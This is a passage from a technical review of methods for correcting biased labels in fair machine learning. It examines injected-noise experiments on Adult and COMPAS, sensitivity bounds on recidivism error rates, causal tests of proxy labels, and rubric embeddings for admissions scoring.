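The preprint constrains the proxy y′ even less. It converts y′ into a probability with the sigmoid function, so the predicted label is positive when y′ is above zero. But a separate network with a hidden layer predicts the recorded label ỹ from y′. If every proxy value increased by 5, this network could subtract 5 and make the same predictions. It could also undo a change of sign. In both cases, H(ỹ | y′) would stay the same, but some people's predicted labels could switch from negative to positive. The weighted loss doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the classifier f, which uses z rather than the proxy.

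A designer could fix the decoder so that a higher y′ always means a higher chance of a positive record. This would settle the direction of y′, but setting the cut-off would still require a known flip rate, a known share of ideal positives or some correct labels.

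## What the experiments on recovered labels show

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their network could recover ideal labels by flipping some labels in existing data sets, training the network on the altered data, and measuring how well it predicted the original labels.

### How the tests work

Both papers use the same three data sets. One is synthetic, with 10,800 people who have two features each. The others are Adult, with 30,717 people grouped by sex, and COMPAS, with 5,554 defendants grouped by race. Each of the ten runs trains on a random 90% of the people and tests on the rest.

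In the 2022 preprint, Zhang and colleagues flip a share ρ of the protected group's positive training labels to negative, and the same share of the privileged group's negative training labels to positive. They leave the test labels unchanged. They assume the observed labels are clean because, they say, nobody can observe ideal labels in real data. The 2023 paper describes its flips more briefly, but both papers follow earlier work by Wick and colleagues.

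The share of labels that are wrong is smaller than the rate ρ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) reports that 11.3% of the women in Adult are positives. The gap between men and women in the original labels is 20 points, so about 31% of the men are positives. With ρ = 40%, about 4.5% of women's labels and 27% of men's labels become wrong, which is 20% of all labels. More than nine in ten of these errors are men who wrongly get a high-income label. The gap in the recorded labels grows from 20 to 52 points.

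In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues compare their method with five others. Three learn a representation and then train a logistic regression on it: an ordinary variational autoencoder, the fair one by Louizos and colleagues, and the flexibly fair one by Creager and colleagues. The fourth is the group-weighted peer loss. The fifth is CORES², a 2021 method by Cheng and colleagues that filters out examples whose labels seem wrong and ignores groups.

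They score their own method in two ways. One uses the latent label that the network computes, and the other uses a logistic regression trained on the fair representation z. These are the results with ρ = 40%, with accuracy in percent followed by the demographic parity gap in points:

| Method | Synthetic | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 79.7 / 23 | 75.4 / 42 | 65.7 / 23 |
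| Flexibly fair autoencoder | 80.0 / 23 | 76.3 / 37 | 66.3 / 22 |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 79.1 / 25 | 77.7 / 49 | 63.6 / 24 |
| CORES² | 85.3 / 8 | 79.4 / 20 | 66.3 / 18 |
| Group-weighted peer loss | 83.4 / 4 | 74.3 / 20 | 56.8 / 9 |
| Joint method, classifier on z | 84.6 / 5 | 74.8 / 33 | 65.9 / 23 |
| Joint method, latent label | 85.7 / 3 | 80.9 / 19 | 66.5 / 22 |
| Gap in the original labels | 2 | 20 | 15 |

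The latent label is the most accurate on all three data sets. But on Adult, a rule that predicts a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time, with no gap. The ordinary autoencoder only matches that accuracy, and the peer loss and the classifier on z are slightly less accurate.

### Why the latent label holds up better than the representation

On Adult, the latent label is 6 points more accurate than the classifier on z, and its gap is 14 points smaller. Both come from the same trained network, but the classifier on z learns from the flipped labels again, with no correction for them.

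A classifier trained on those labels will learn very different cut-offs for men and women if it can tell the groups apart. With ρ = 40%, a man with a 17% chance of a high income has a 50% chance of a positive label, while a woman needs an 83% chance of a high income to be as likely to get one.

The representation evidently lets the classifier tell women and men apart to some extent. With a gap of 33 points, someone who saw only the classifier's predictions could guess a person's sex correctly about two times in three, in a sample with equal numbers of men and women. Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that z cannot distinguish the groups, because women and men overlap so much in a plot of z. But the plot compresses z to two dimensions, which can hide information about the group that z still contains.

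The representation fails only when the noise is high. On Adult, the classifier on z and the latent label have almost the same accuracy at 20% noise (83.2% and 83.1%) and differ by a percentage point at 30% noise. On the other two data sets, they differ by no more than about a percentage point even at 40% noise.

This is still a serious weakness, because developers who reuse z and have only biased labels would repeat the step that failed here. They could instead train on the network's latent labels, but neither paper tests this.

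### How large the lead is

CORES² is the strongest competitor on Adult at 40%. It is 1.5 points less accurate than the latent label, and their gaps are within a point of each other. The accuracy lead is small, since both methods' accuracies have a standard deviation of more than a point across the ten splits. CORES² has no fairness term, so apparently a method that handles wrong labels in general can prevent most of the extra unfairness in this test.

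CORES² does much worse at low noise rates. At ρ = 10%, its accuracy is 78.2%, while the latent label and the flexibly fair autoencoder both reach 82.7%. A simpler method comes close to the joint method at each end of the range, but no single one does so at both. The joint method's consistency is probably the best evidence for it.

Even when no labels in the synthetic data are flipped, the joint method's latent label is 86.8% accurate, compared with 86.5% for the peer loss and 86.2% for the ordinary autoencoder. By contrast, accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied their corrections to Adult without flipping any labels. But because the joint method does slightly better even on clean labels, part of its advantage may come from the network's design rather than from correcting labels.

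On COMPAS, the latent label has the highest accuracy at every noise rate, but its lead over the best competitor is at most 2 points and only 0.2 at ρ = 40%. Its parity gap is between 21 and 24 points, well above the 15 points in the original labels. The peer loss has a gap of 14 or 15 points at the three lower rates, but is 5 to 7 points less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues dismiss the peer loss's small gap at ρ = 40% as due to poor predictions, which is reasonable when accuracy is below 60%. That doesn't explain the gap for CORES², which is 4 points smaller than the latent label's at nearly the same accuracy.

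The preprint reported that the joint method had a smaller gap on COMPAS than the three autoencoders, the only methods it was compared with. This result does not hold throughout the 2023 table. At ρ = 10%, the variational fair autoencoder has a gap of 18 points, while the latent label has a gap of 24.

The results for equal opportunity are similarly mixed. At ρ = 40%, the latent label's gap in true positive rates is 10 points on Adult, smaller than any competitor's. On COMPAS it is 19 points, while four of the five competitors have gaps between 13 and 15.

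COMPAS is also a doubtful test of whether a method removes bias. Flipping labels at ρ = 40% shifts the difference between the groups' recorded rates by at least 34 points, whichever outcome counts as positive. Yet the ordinary autoencoder, which treats the recorded labels as correct, has a gap of 25 points at ρ = 10% and 23 at ρ = 40%. The flips did not make its predictions less equal, so the other methods had little added unfairness to remove.

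Neither paper states whether a positive label in COMPAS means rearrest. If it does, the flips delete rearrests from Black defendants' records and add them to White defendants' records. Critics of arrest data suspect the opposite bias.

### Two attributes and borderline cases

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that combined race and sex. It still used only two groups per dataset, comparing Black women with everyone else in Adult and Black men with everyone else in COMPAS. The protected group in Adult has only 1,943 members.

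All the autoencoder baselines did badly on this version of Adult. With ρ = 40%, the ordinary autoencoder was 66.9% accurate, while always predicting a low income would be 75% accurate. The latent label reached 80.0% with a gap of 20 points, and CORES² reached 77.9% with the same gap.

The larger share of wrong labels is a more direct explanation for the difficulty than the unequal group sizes that Zhang and colleagues cite. Nearly everyone is now in the privileged group, where undeserved positives arise, so a rate of 40% makes about 28% of all labels wrong instead of 20%. On COMPAS, where the groups are about equal in size, the latent label was 70.0% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and the ordinary autoencoder was 67.6% accurate with a gap of 19 points.

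A third test on Adult uses instance-dependent noise. The closer a person is to the decision boundary, the more likely their label is to flip. This turned out to be easier for most methods:

| Method | Group-dependent noise, 40% | Instance-dependent noise, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 75.4 / 42 | 79.6 / 16 |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 77.7 / 49 | 75.1 / 23 |
| CORES² | 79.4 / 20 | 79.1 / 18 |
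| Group-weighted peer loss | 74.3 / 20 | 76.4 / 17 |
| Joint method, classifier on z | 74.8 / 33 | 80.9 / 12 |
| Joint method, latent label | 80.9 / 19 | 81.2 / 16 |

The label flips in this test, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, depend on the distance to the boundary, not on the group, so they do not directly favour men over women. The ordinary autoencoder's gap is accordingly no larger than the latent label's. The errors also fall on people who would be hard for any classifier to place. A consistent prejudice, such as rejecting every graduate of one college, would be a much harder case.

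Islam and colleagues show that the pattern of label errors can matter a lot, even when the error rate is nearly the same. They used labelled photographs to test Co-Teaching, a method in which two networks train each other on the examples that are easiest to fit. When imperfect classifiers produced the labels and about 48% were wrong, Co-Teaching reached 65.8% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training. When classifiers labelled degraded copies of the photographs and about 49% of the labels were wrong, Co-Teaching fell to 44.9%, while ordinary training reached 60.6%.

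In the second case, the errors were concentrated. For instance, many different objects had been labelled "frog", which made the wrong labels easy to learn. Islam and colleagues also built a version of Adult with concentrated errors, but they have not trained these methods on it. The joint method's success with one kind of random flip is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work with other errors.

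### An ablation that does not match the main results

An ablation removes parts of a model to find out what each one contributes. In the 2023 ablation, the full model is 83.8% accurate on Adult with ρ = 40%, but in the main table its accuracy on the same data set at the same rate is 80.9%. The difference of 2.9 points is larger than the standard deviation of either figure and about twice the model's lead over CORES².

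The higher figure would mean that the flips had almost no effect on accuracy, since the logistic regression that Wang and colleagues trained on Adult's original labels was also 83.8% accurate.

The explanation is probably that Zhang and colleagues carried the 2023 ablation over from the preprint's earlier model. The four accuracies in the 2023 ablation are 83.8%, 80.5%, 79.2% and 78.5%, and those in the preprint are 83.83%, 80.50%, 79.22% and 78.51%. The four parity gaps also agree after rounding. Two different models are unlikely to produce the same eight figures, and these models have different objectives, since only the preprint's includes the loss that gives less weight to suspicious records.

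If so, it is better to read the ablation in the preprint, where Zhang and colleagues separate the weighted loss from the two terms that train the proxy label and s to predict the records:

| Parts of the 2022 model | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 80.5% | 28 points |
| With the two prediction terms | 80.8% | 12 points |
| With the weighted loss | 79.9% | 5 points |
| With both | 83.8% | 16 points |

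Each addition reduces the gap on its own, but accuracy rises only when both are used. Without the weighted loss, accuracy is 80.8%, very close to the 80.9% in the 2023 main table. The weighted loss, which the later model leaves out, may have added about 3 points of accuracy. This is uncertain because the models differ in other ways and the preprint does not give the noise rate for its ablation.

The version with the smallest gap between groups, 5 points, is not the most accurate. The original labels have a gap of 20 points, and the full model's gap of 16 points is close to that. Which version is better depends on whether one trusts the original labels.

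### Choosing settings without knowing the noise

The results depend on β, the weight on predicting the recorded label from s. On Adult at ρ = 40%, Zhang and colleagues obtained these figures:

| β | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.7% | 22 points |
| 0.3 | 79.2% | 19 points |
| 0.5 | 80.8% | 18 points |
| 0.7 | 80.9% | 19 points |

The last row is identical to the result in the main table. With β = 0.1 or 0.3, the latent label would have been less accurate than CORES². Changing α or γ made little difference.

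The 2023 paper describes only a training set and a test set, with no validation set for choosing β. The preprint's rule is to set β to 0.1 when the flip rate is below 30% and to 0.5 when it is 35% or more. Zhang and colleagues could apply this rule because they had flipped the labels themselves, but a designer with real records would have to estimate the rate.

Choosing β by accuracy on held-out records would be unreliable too, since those records contain the same bias. The sufficiency penalty of Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi did worse on the Adult dataset with uniform errors when they chose its settings using recorded labels.

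### Predicting labels is not the same as restoring them

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues score a correction method by the share of original labels it restores. The papers on the joint method do not report this share for the training data, but one can compare the latent label's accuracy on test data with the share of training records that are still correct. About half of ρ is the share of wrong records in both Adult and the synthetic data, which gives:

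| Flip rate ρ | Correct records, either data set | Latent label, Adult | Latent label, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 82.7% | 86.3% |
| 20% | 90% | 83.1% | 86.3% |
| 30% | 85% | 81.1% | 86.0% |
| 40% | 80% | 80.9% | 85.7% |

Replacing Adult's records with the latent labels at ρ = 10% would probably raise the share of wrong labels from 5% to about 17%. At ρ = 40%, the replacement would leave about as many wrong labels as before but narrow the gap between the groups from 52 points to 19. On COMPAS at the same rate, between 77% and 83% of the records are still correct, compared with 66.5% of the latent labels. There is a clear gain only on the synthetic data at the highest rate.

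This is because the latent label, unlike the posterior of Choi and colleagues, does not use the person's own recorded label. Income is hard to predict from features, so a recorded label with a 20% chance of being wrong can still be better evidence than the prediction.

The latent label is more useful for new people, who have no record yet. For them, 80.9% accuracy is good given how badly distorted the training data are. But this shows that the classifier is robust to label errors, which is a more modest achievement than recovering each person's ideal label.

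### What injected errors can test

The original Adult labels, which these tests treat as ideal, are positive for 31% of men and 11% of women, so a latent label that agreed with them perfectly would have a parity gap of 20 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore praise the latent label for having a gap close to the original labels' gap, but they also state that a lower gap means less unfairness. These two standards conflict whenever the original labels are positive at different rates for the two groups.

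On this data set, the test even penalises the method for achieving its stated aim of separating z from the group. If z were fully independent of a person's sex, the latent label would satisfy parity and so would disagree with the test labels for at least 6.6% of people, however good the network was. The actual latent label has a gap of 19 points, so it still depends on sex.

The result is not evidence that the network can find fair labels in records that were biased from the start. If the Adult labels are as biased against women as the model of Choi and colleagues estimated, a latent label with a gap of 19 points reproduces most of that bias. If Adult's incomes are accurate, the only label errors were those that researchers added, and the result shows that the network can ignore them.

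This problem is common in the field. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that when nobody can measure the true labels, methods for repairing labels must assume how common true positives are in each group, and these assumptions may be wrong. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call their starting data "assumedly clean". They also warn that checks against corrected test labels need careful interpretation, because nobody can determine the unbiased labels.

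Injected errors are still useful because they let a researcher vary the amount of bias while keeping everything else the same. A method that fails even under these conditions is unlikely to work on real bias. The tests here show convincingly that autoencoders trained as if the labels were correct can become both inaccurate and unfair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) confirms the damage from label errors with different experiments. Unfairness grew in every experiment as the researchers flipped more of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, and it grew considerably more than when they made that group rarer in the training data.

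That study also found that once 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out of the training data gave fairer results than including it. The tests of the joint method lack this simple baseline, which a more complicated correction should at least outperform.

### Later work

Zhang and colleagues have published their code, but no independent replication of the joint method seems to have appeared. Some of them cite the method in a 2024 paper on data selection, but there they compare their new approach only with other data selection methods. They tested the new approach on photographs, again with labels they had flipped themselves.

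*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) develops a related idea for label noise in general. Its method, LaT-IB, also learns two representations, but one is for the clean labels and the other for the noise, whereas the joint method's second representation is for the group. Training consists of a warm-up, a phase called knowledge injection, and robust training. LaT-IB did better than earlier bottleneck methods in several noisy settings. It is not designed for fairness between groups, so these results do not show whether the joint method's use of sensitive information works.

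In 2026, Parikh and colleagues still described correcting label bias as a "crucial unmet need" when the true labels or the bias are unknown. A stronger test of the joint method would use data with both a naturally biased label and a separately measured one, such as the school data in *ABCFair*.

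## The view that labels should be measured again or their errors bounded

Estimates of flip rates can depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Fogliato and colleagues applied two standard estimators to the COMPAS data to estimate the share of White reoffenders who had no new arrest on record. The first estimator, which assumes that someone in each group is certain to reoffend, gave 12% to 18%, depending on the classifier. The second, which assumes that reoffending can be predicted perfectly from people's features, gave 54% or 55%. For Black reoffenders, the first gave 7% to 12% and the second 42% to 44%.

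If the records don't show what the ideal labels are, an auditor can report how much label error would overturn a finding. Researchers can also collect evidence from outside those records. Both approaches rely less on a model of the errors than correcting the labels does. But a range of possible errors may be too wide to be useful, and a second measurement may be biased too.

### How much error would overturn a finding

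Fogliato and colleagues treat an arrest as a noisy record of an offence. In their main analysis, they assume that nobody was falsely arrested and that the records of Black defendants are correct. The only mislabelled people are then White defendants who reoffended but were not arrested, whom they call hidden recidivists. Let h be the share of White defendants who are hidden recidivists. The analysis assumes nothing about which White defendants these are, so it also covers instance-dependent noise.

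COMPAS refers to both a commercial risk score from 1 to 10 and the data set. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted scores of 5 and above as high risk. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had a high-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had a low-risk score. A popular explanation is that these gaps are a side effect of different rearrest rates (51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants). Fogliato and colleagues tested this explanation by setting h to 0.12, which makes the reoffending rates equal.

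Among all White defendants, let f be the share with a high-risk score and no new arrest, g the share with a low-risk score and a new arrest, and q the share with a new arrest. If a share c of the hidden recidivists had a high-risk score, the true error rates are

FPR = (f − c·h) / (1 − q − h)
FNR = (g + (1 − c)h) / (q + h),

where FNR, the false negative rate, is one minus the true positive rate. Nobody knows c, but it must be between 0 and 1, and these two extremes give a range for each rate. With ProPublica's counts, the ranges are:

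| | Black defendants, recorded | White defendants, recorded | White defendants, h = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5% to 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

Neither range of error rates for White defendants reaches the figure for Black defendants, so equal reoffending rates would not remove the gaps and could easily widen them. The gap in false positive rates narrows only if fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists had a high-risk score, and the gap in false negative rates narrows only if more than 52% did, so at most one gap can narrow. Under group-dependent noise, 52% of the hidden recidivists would have a high-risk score, the same share as among the recorded recidivists. For White defendants, the false negative rate would then stay at 48%, but the false positive rate would fall to 16%.

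The finding in the score's favour is much more fragile. Defenders of COMPAS argued that a given score means the same risk of rearrest in both groups, so it satisfies group sufficiency. In one statistical test, Fogliato and colleagues found that the score could fail as a predictor of reoffending with h at 0.04, and would fail with h at 0.07 whichever White defendants were the hidden recidivists. In another test, 20 hidden recidivists among the roughly 2,450 White defendants were enough to make the score fail, if all 20 had a score of 8. When they limited the hidden recidivists at each score to 10% of the recorded ones, they needed 30 to make it fail.

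Their second example is a risk score built from data on people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006. It overestimated the risk of rearrest for White offenders, so a designer might want to lower their scores. But if 1,001 White offenders had reoffended without being rearrested (6.9% of all White reoffenders), the original score would pass a fairness test as a predictor of reoffending. Lowering White offenders' scores would then make it less fair.

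These are worst cases, and they don't show how likely the errors are. The bounds can also be too wide to be informative. With h at 0.12, the AUC for White defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. If the records of Black defendants also contain errors, each group has its own range, and the direction of the true gap may be uncertain unless the errors in both groups are bounded.

The recorded labels also contain a more ordinary mistake. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in building the data set inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The value of h that equalises reoffending would still have to be recalculated, because it depends on the groups' rearrest rates.

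### A second record of offending

Police reports of crimes can help narrow the range, because they include offences that did not lead to an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* examines about 3.5 million violent offences in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest for 56% of the offences by White offenders and 42% of those by Black offenders. The gap was largest for aggravated assault (62% and 44%) and robbery (36% and 19%), and small for murder (73% and 67%) and rape (27% and 25%). A violent offence was therefore more likely to go without an arrest if the offender was Black, which is the reverse of what the sensitivity analysis assumed.

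Much of the gap comes from where the offences happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest for 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar. The COMPAS data come from one county in Florida, which is not among the 16 states, so the overall gap is a poor guide to the gap in that county. COMPAS also predicts arrests for all kinds of offences, and for marijuana the disparity in arrests is in the opposite direction.

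This second record has its own errors. It leaves out crimes that nobody reported, and some police agencies may leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high. Some arrests are wrongful, and victims may describe an offender incorrectly. The data also classify most Hispanic people as White. The researchers tried to separate the effect of race from the circumstances of each crime, but the size and even the direction of the estimated effect depended on which sample of crimes they used. They conclude that these data alone cannot correct the bias in arrest records.

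The chance of arrest per offence also differs from the chance per person. A defendant who commits three offences can be arrested for any of them. If each offence had a 42% chance of leading to arrest, independent of the others, the defendant would have an 80% chance of being arrested at least once. At 56% per offence, the chance would be 91%. The flip rates for "rearrested within two years" would then be 20% and 9%, much lower than the 58% and 44% of offences that lead to no arrest. An analyst would need to know how often people reoffend to make this conversion.

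### When one label can stand in for another

Mhasawade and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out what an audit on a recorded label can establish about the ideal one. The answer depends on which of the two causes the other. A diagnosis is an effect of the illness. But a recorded label can also be a cause of the outcome of interest, as when a short-term result stands in for a long-term one. The criteria for group sufficiency are:

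| Recorded label ỹ | It is unbiased if | What an audit on ỹ can establish |
|---|---|---|
| An effect of y | ỹ is independent of a given y | A score that fails on ỹ also fails on y |
| A cause of y | y is independent of a given ỹ | A score that passes on ỹ also passes on y |

In their diagrams, a person's features affect the second label, y, only through the first, ỹ, so the chance of a positive y depends only on ỹ. The lower row follows from this. If people with the same score have the same chance of a positive ỹ in both groups, they also have the same chance of a positive y. The reverse inferences need further assumptions.

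If the group affects the second label in some other way, the recorded label is biased. A score that passes the test with the recorded label will then normally fail it with the ideal label, unless the effects cancel out.

Mhasawade and colleagues showed this with synthetic health insurance data for 48,784 patient-years, modelled on the US programme that selected patients by predicted cost. They treated medical spending as the biased label and the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased one. When the model did not use race as an input, White patients had higher spending than Black patients with the same risk score, but fewer chronic conditions. Adding race to the inputs made spending about equal at a given score but widened the gap in chronic conditions. An auditor with only the spending data would have recorded this change as an improvement.

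The method requires at least one unbiased label, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to find a biased label without one. If two labels lead to opposite conclusions, something is wrong, but deciding which label to trust requires knowledge from outside the data. The count of chronic conditions may also be wrong, because patients with less access to care may have fewer of their conditions diagnosed. If this affects Black patients more, the real gap is larger than the measured one. The conclusion would still hold in that case, but only because the likely direction of the second error is known.

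### Testing an intervention with matched applicants

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) reused a randomised experiment on age discrimination in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés for each job were comparable apart from the applicant's age, so the ideal callback rates were equal by design, as in the other résumé experiments. Applicants aged 29 to 31 received callbacks 19% of the time, compared with 14% for applicants aged 49 to 51 or 64 to 66.

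The researchers trained classifiers to predict callbacks and counted the top 16% of predictions as positive. They measured fairness by subtracting the older group's false positive rate from the younger group's, so a positive number means the classifier favours younger applicants. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the difference was 3.8 points.

They then tried a common intervention, deleting older applicants without a callback from the training data until the two callback rates were equal. On the original test labels, the difference became −3.1 points, which suggests a slight preference for older applicants. On test labels the researchers had repaired, it was 4.2 points in favour of younger applicants. A neural network with the same intervention had a difference of 9.5 points on the repaired labels, which the paper's abstract reports as a disparity of about 10%.

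The repair uses individual treatment effects, which here means how much being younger would raise a particular applicant's chance of a callback. A random forest predicts each applicant's chance twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one, and subtracting the second prediction from the first gives the estimated effect. The algorithm then removes callbacks from the younger applicants with the largest effects and gives the same number to older applicants, until the callback rates match. Training on the repaired labels reduced the forest's difference from 4.2 to 1.7 points and lowered its AUC by about one point.

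The experiment strongly supports equal callback rates, but an average effect doesn't determine which labels to flip. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the applicants' true quality. Their models had an AUC of only 0.58 or 0.59 without any intervention, so the forest's estimates for individuals are probably rough. Taking callbacks from one group and giving as many to the other is also a choice, since the gap alone doesn't show which kind of error caused it.

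Another problem with the printed algorithm is that, among older applicants without a callback, it selects those with the smallest estimated effect of age, although these are the people whose age made the least difference. If one applicant's chance would rise from 10% to 25% with a younger age and another's would fall from 14% to 12%, the second gets the callback. The 2025 preprint by Sariola and colleagues also lists the type of résumé among the inputs, with values such as "young" and "old". If the forest relies on this column, changing only the age group will understate the effect of age.

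The repair alone also cannot explain the reported change from −3.1 to 4.2 points, so the two evaluations must have differed in some other way. By the published counts, equal callback rates require about 408 flips in each group, or 2% of all labels. Even if the classifier had predicted a positive label for everyone whose label was flipped, the flips would have raised the difference by only about 5.5 points. That could still change the sign, from −3.1 to 2.4, but the size of the remaining disparity is uncertain.

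The low disparity after training on repaired labels is even weaker evidence, because the same procedure repaired the test labels. A model that learns the procedure's pattern of flips will do well on a test with the same pattern, whether or not the right people received callbacks.

### Auditing labels without a second measurement

Often nobody can run an experiment or measure the labels again, so Parikh and colleagues look for signs of bias in the labels themselves. They apply confident learning to outlines in images, pixel by pixel, and divide the number of suspect pixels by the area that the given and predicted outlines cover together. They also measure the direction of the errors by subtracting the number of pixels that seem wrongly left out of an outline from the number that seem wrongly included.

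Measuring labels again can reveal a problem that an ordinary audit misses. In the face photographs, the researchers shrank some of the women's outlines and compared accuracy for men and women. Accuracy is usually measured as the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover. When the researchers shrank three quarters of the women's outlines instead of half, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the given outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct ones.

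When the researchers shrank half of the women's outlines, the direction measure was −6.1%, which correctly indicates missing area. It weakened to −2.9% when they shrank all of the women's outlines, and the suspected error rate weakened too. The audit was also poor at detecting small errors. In microscope images of cells, looser outlines changed only about 4% of the pixels, and the suspected error rate for the affected group fell from 10.1% to 9.9%.

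Parikh and colleagues also propose a correction. Their network learns a separate outlining style for each group, and training leaves out the edges of outlines in the group whose labels are suspect. At prediction time, the network applies the style of the better-labelled group to everyone. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, the best version reduced the gap on correct labels from 5.5 to 0.5 points, while an equalised-odds penalty gave a gap of 5.7. When all of the women's outlines were shrunk, learning the styles alone reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points.

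However, the designer has to know which group has the better labels. An automatic version that chose the group with the lower training loss reduced the two gaps only to 4.2 and 16.1 points. A group may also have a low loss because its images are easier. If every group's labels are biased, the network will reproduce the bias of whichever group it follows. Parikh and colleagues therefore recommend that an expert inspect the labels, or that someone verify a small sample, before the designer chooses a group.

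### Restricting what the model can see

A designer who can't get better labels can limit what a model can learn from the biased ones. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as ideal. They then added an average of b points to men's scores and subtracted an average of b points from women's, with b between 0 and 2.5.

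They define a model's bias as the average difference between its predictions for a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of the same application. A language model made these versions by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. If the label error e depends only on the group, the bias has three parts:

bias when trained on ỹ = bias when trained on y + [E(e | man) − E(e | woman)] · Δ.

The first part is the bias that the model would have even with correct labels. The second is the difference between the groups' average label errors, here 2b. The third, Δ, is how much, on average, changing an application from female- to male-presenting raises the probability that the applicant is a man, as estimated from the model's representation of the application. If the change doesn't affect the representation, Δ is zero and this kind of label bias can't affect the measure.

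A standard text embedding, which turns each document into a list of numbers, responded to them strongly, with Δ = 0.91. The bias with correct labels was about −0.64, slightly against men, so the formula gives a bias of 1.18 points in favour of men when b = 1. At b = 2.5, the model's top 20% of applicants included almost no women.

Rubric embeddings replace the text with answers to questions that matter for the decision. Isley and colleagues worked with admissions staff to define 396 measures, such as coursework, grades and work experience, and used language models to score each application on them. Models trained on these scores had practically no bias at any value of b. The classes they selected were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores.

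The alternatives show why restricting the inputs helps. Removing names and pronouns before embedding the text was not enough, because a model could still predict gender from the embedding with an AUC of 81%, compared with 62% from the rubric. Making the embedding uncorrelated with gender also removed real differences in qualifications, so it pushed decisions towards demographic parity and selected weaker classes. A fair representation has the same drawback when ideal positives are more common in one group. A model with both the text embedding and the rubric predicted the biased scores better than a model with the rubric alone, but predicted the original scores worse, because the extra information in the text mainly helped it learn the bias.

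A bias of zero on this measure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rubric leaves out the names and pronouns that the test changes. But the rubric still contains some information about gender. If an applicant's answers imply a 40% chance of being a man, a model that fits the biased scores perfectly will learn an average error of 0.4b − 0.6b, or −0.2b. With b = 2.5, this error lowers the applicant's score by half a point, and the test can't detect it.

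The rubric also doesn't protect against bias in how past decisions weighed legitimate qualifications. When Isley and colleagues made the labels favour applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, the rubric model still showed no bias on their test. But the quality of the selected class fell as this advantage grew, because the rubric includes what applicants studied.

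Building a rubric takes considerable time and expertise, and the language models that fill it in may make different errors for different groups. The admissions test favoured the rubric because staff from the same programme helped write it and had produced the scores used as ideal labels. If they had undervalued some kind of experience in both, the comparison would not have revealed it.

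## Whether the ideal label can be identified, and what makes it ideal

The admissions study could rank its models because its researchers chose to treat the officers' original scores as ideal. A designer with only biased records has no such scores to compare against. Whether the records determine the ideal label is a statistical question, but what makes a label ideal is partly a question of values. The methods described so far differ on both questions.

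### Two worlds with the same records

In the running example, 300 of the 1,000 people in group B have a positive label. At least two different worlds fit that number:

| Group B | World with errors | World without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal positives | 500 | 300 |
| Ideal positives with a negative label | 200 | 0 |
| Recorded positives | 300 | 300 |
| Chance of a positive record, given x | 0.6 · P(y = 1 \| x) | P(y = 1 \| x) |

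Features don't reveal whether the records contain errors. Suppose that in the world with errors, people's chances of being an ideal positive are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and their chances of a positive record are 60% as large, so they are spread evenly between 0% and 60%. In the world without errors, the chances of being an ideal positive are spread evenly between 0% and 60%. The records follow the same pattern in both worlds, so more data or a better model can't distinguish them. But someone with a 40% chance of a positive record has a 67% chance of being an ideal positive in the world with errors and a 40% chance in the world without them.

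Many worlds in between also fit the recorded data. Blanchard and colleagues describe the full set of contamination rates that fit a given pair of recorded classes when α + β < 1. By their formula, α must be zero here, but β can be anywhere from 0 to 2/7, so the share of ideal positives in B can range from 30% to 50%.

### Irreducibility and anchor points

To pick out one solution, Blanchard and colleagues assume mutual irreducibility. Let P₁ be the distribution of features among ideal positives and P₀ the distribution among ideal negatives. The two are mutually irreducible if neither contains a share of the other, so that nobody can write

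P₀ = γP₁ + (1 − γ)Q

with γ above zero and some third distribution Q, or do the same with P₀ and P₁ exchanged. In practice, this means that some people's features make a positive ideal label almost certain, and other people's make a negative one almost certain. The world with errors meets the condition. The world without errors doesn't, because nobody's chance of being an ideal positive is above 60%.

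Anchor points, the people whose ideal labels are certain, then determine the flip rates. If group B contains both certain positives and certain negatives, the peak of 0.6 equals 1 − ε⁺ and the minimum of 0 equals ε⁻, so ε⁺ = 0.4 and ε⁻ = 0.

But the peak is 0.6 in both worlds. A designer needs evidence from outside the records that the people at the peak are ideal positives. This may be easier than judging everyone, because the designer only has to examine the strongest few members of B. If they are all plainly qualified and employers called back only 60% of them, the records contain errors. When the features determine the ideal label perfectly, everyone is an anchor point. Diochnos makes that assumption when explaining how to estimate an upper bound on the noise rate under uniform noise.

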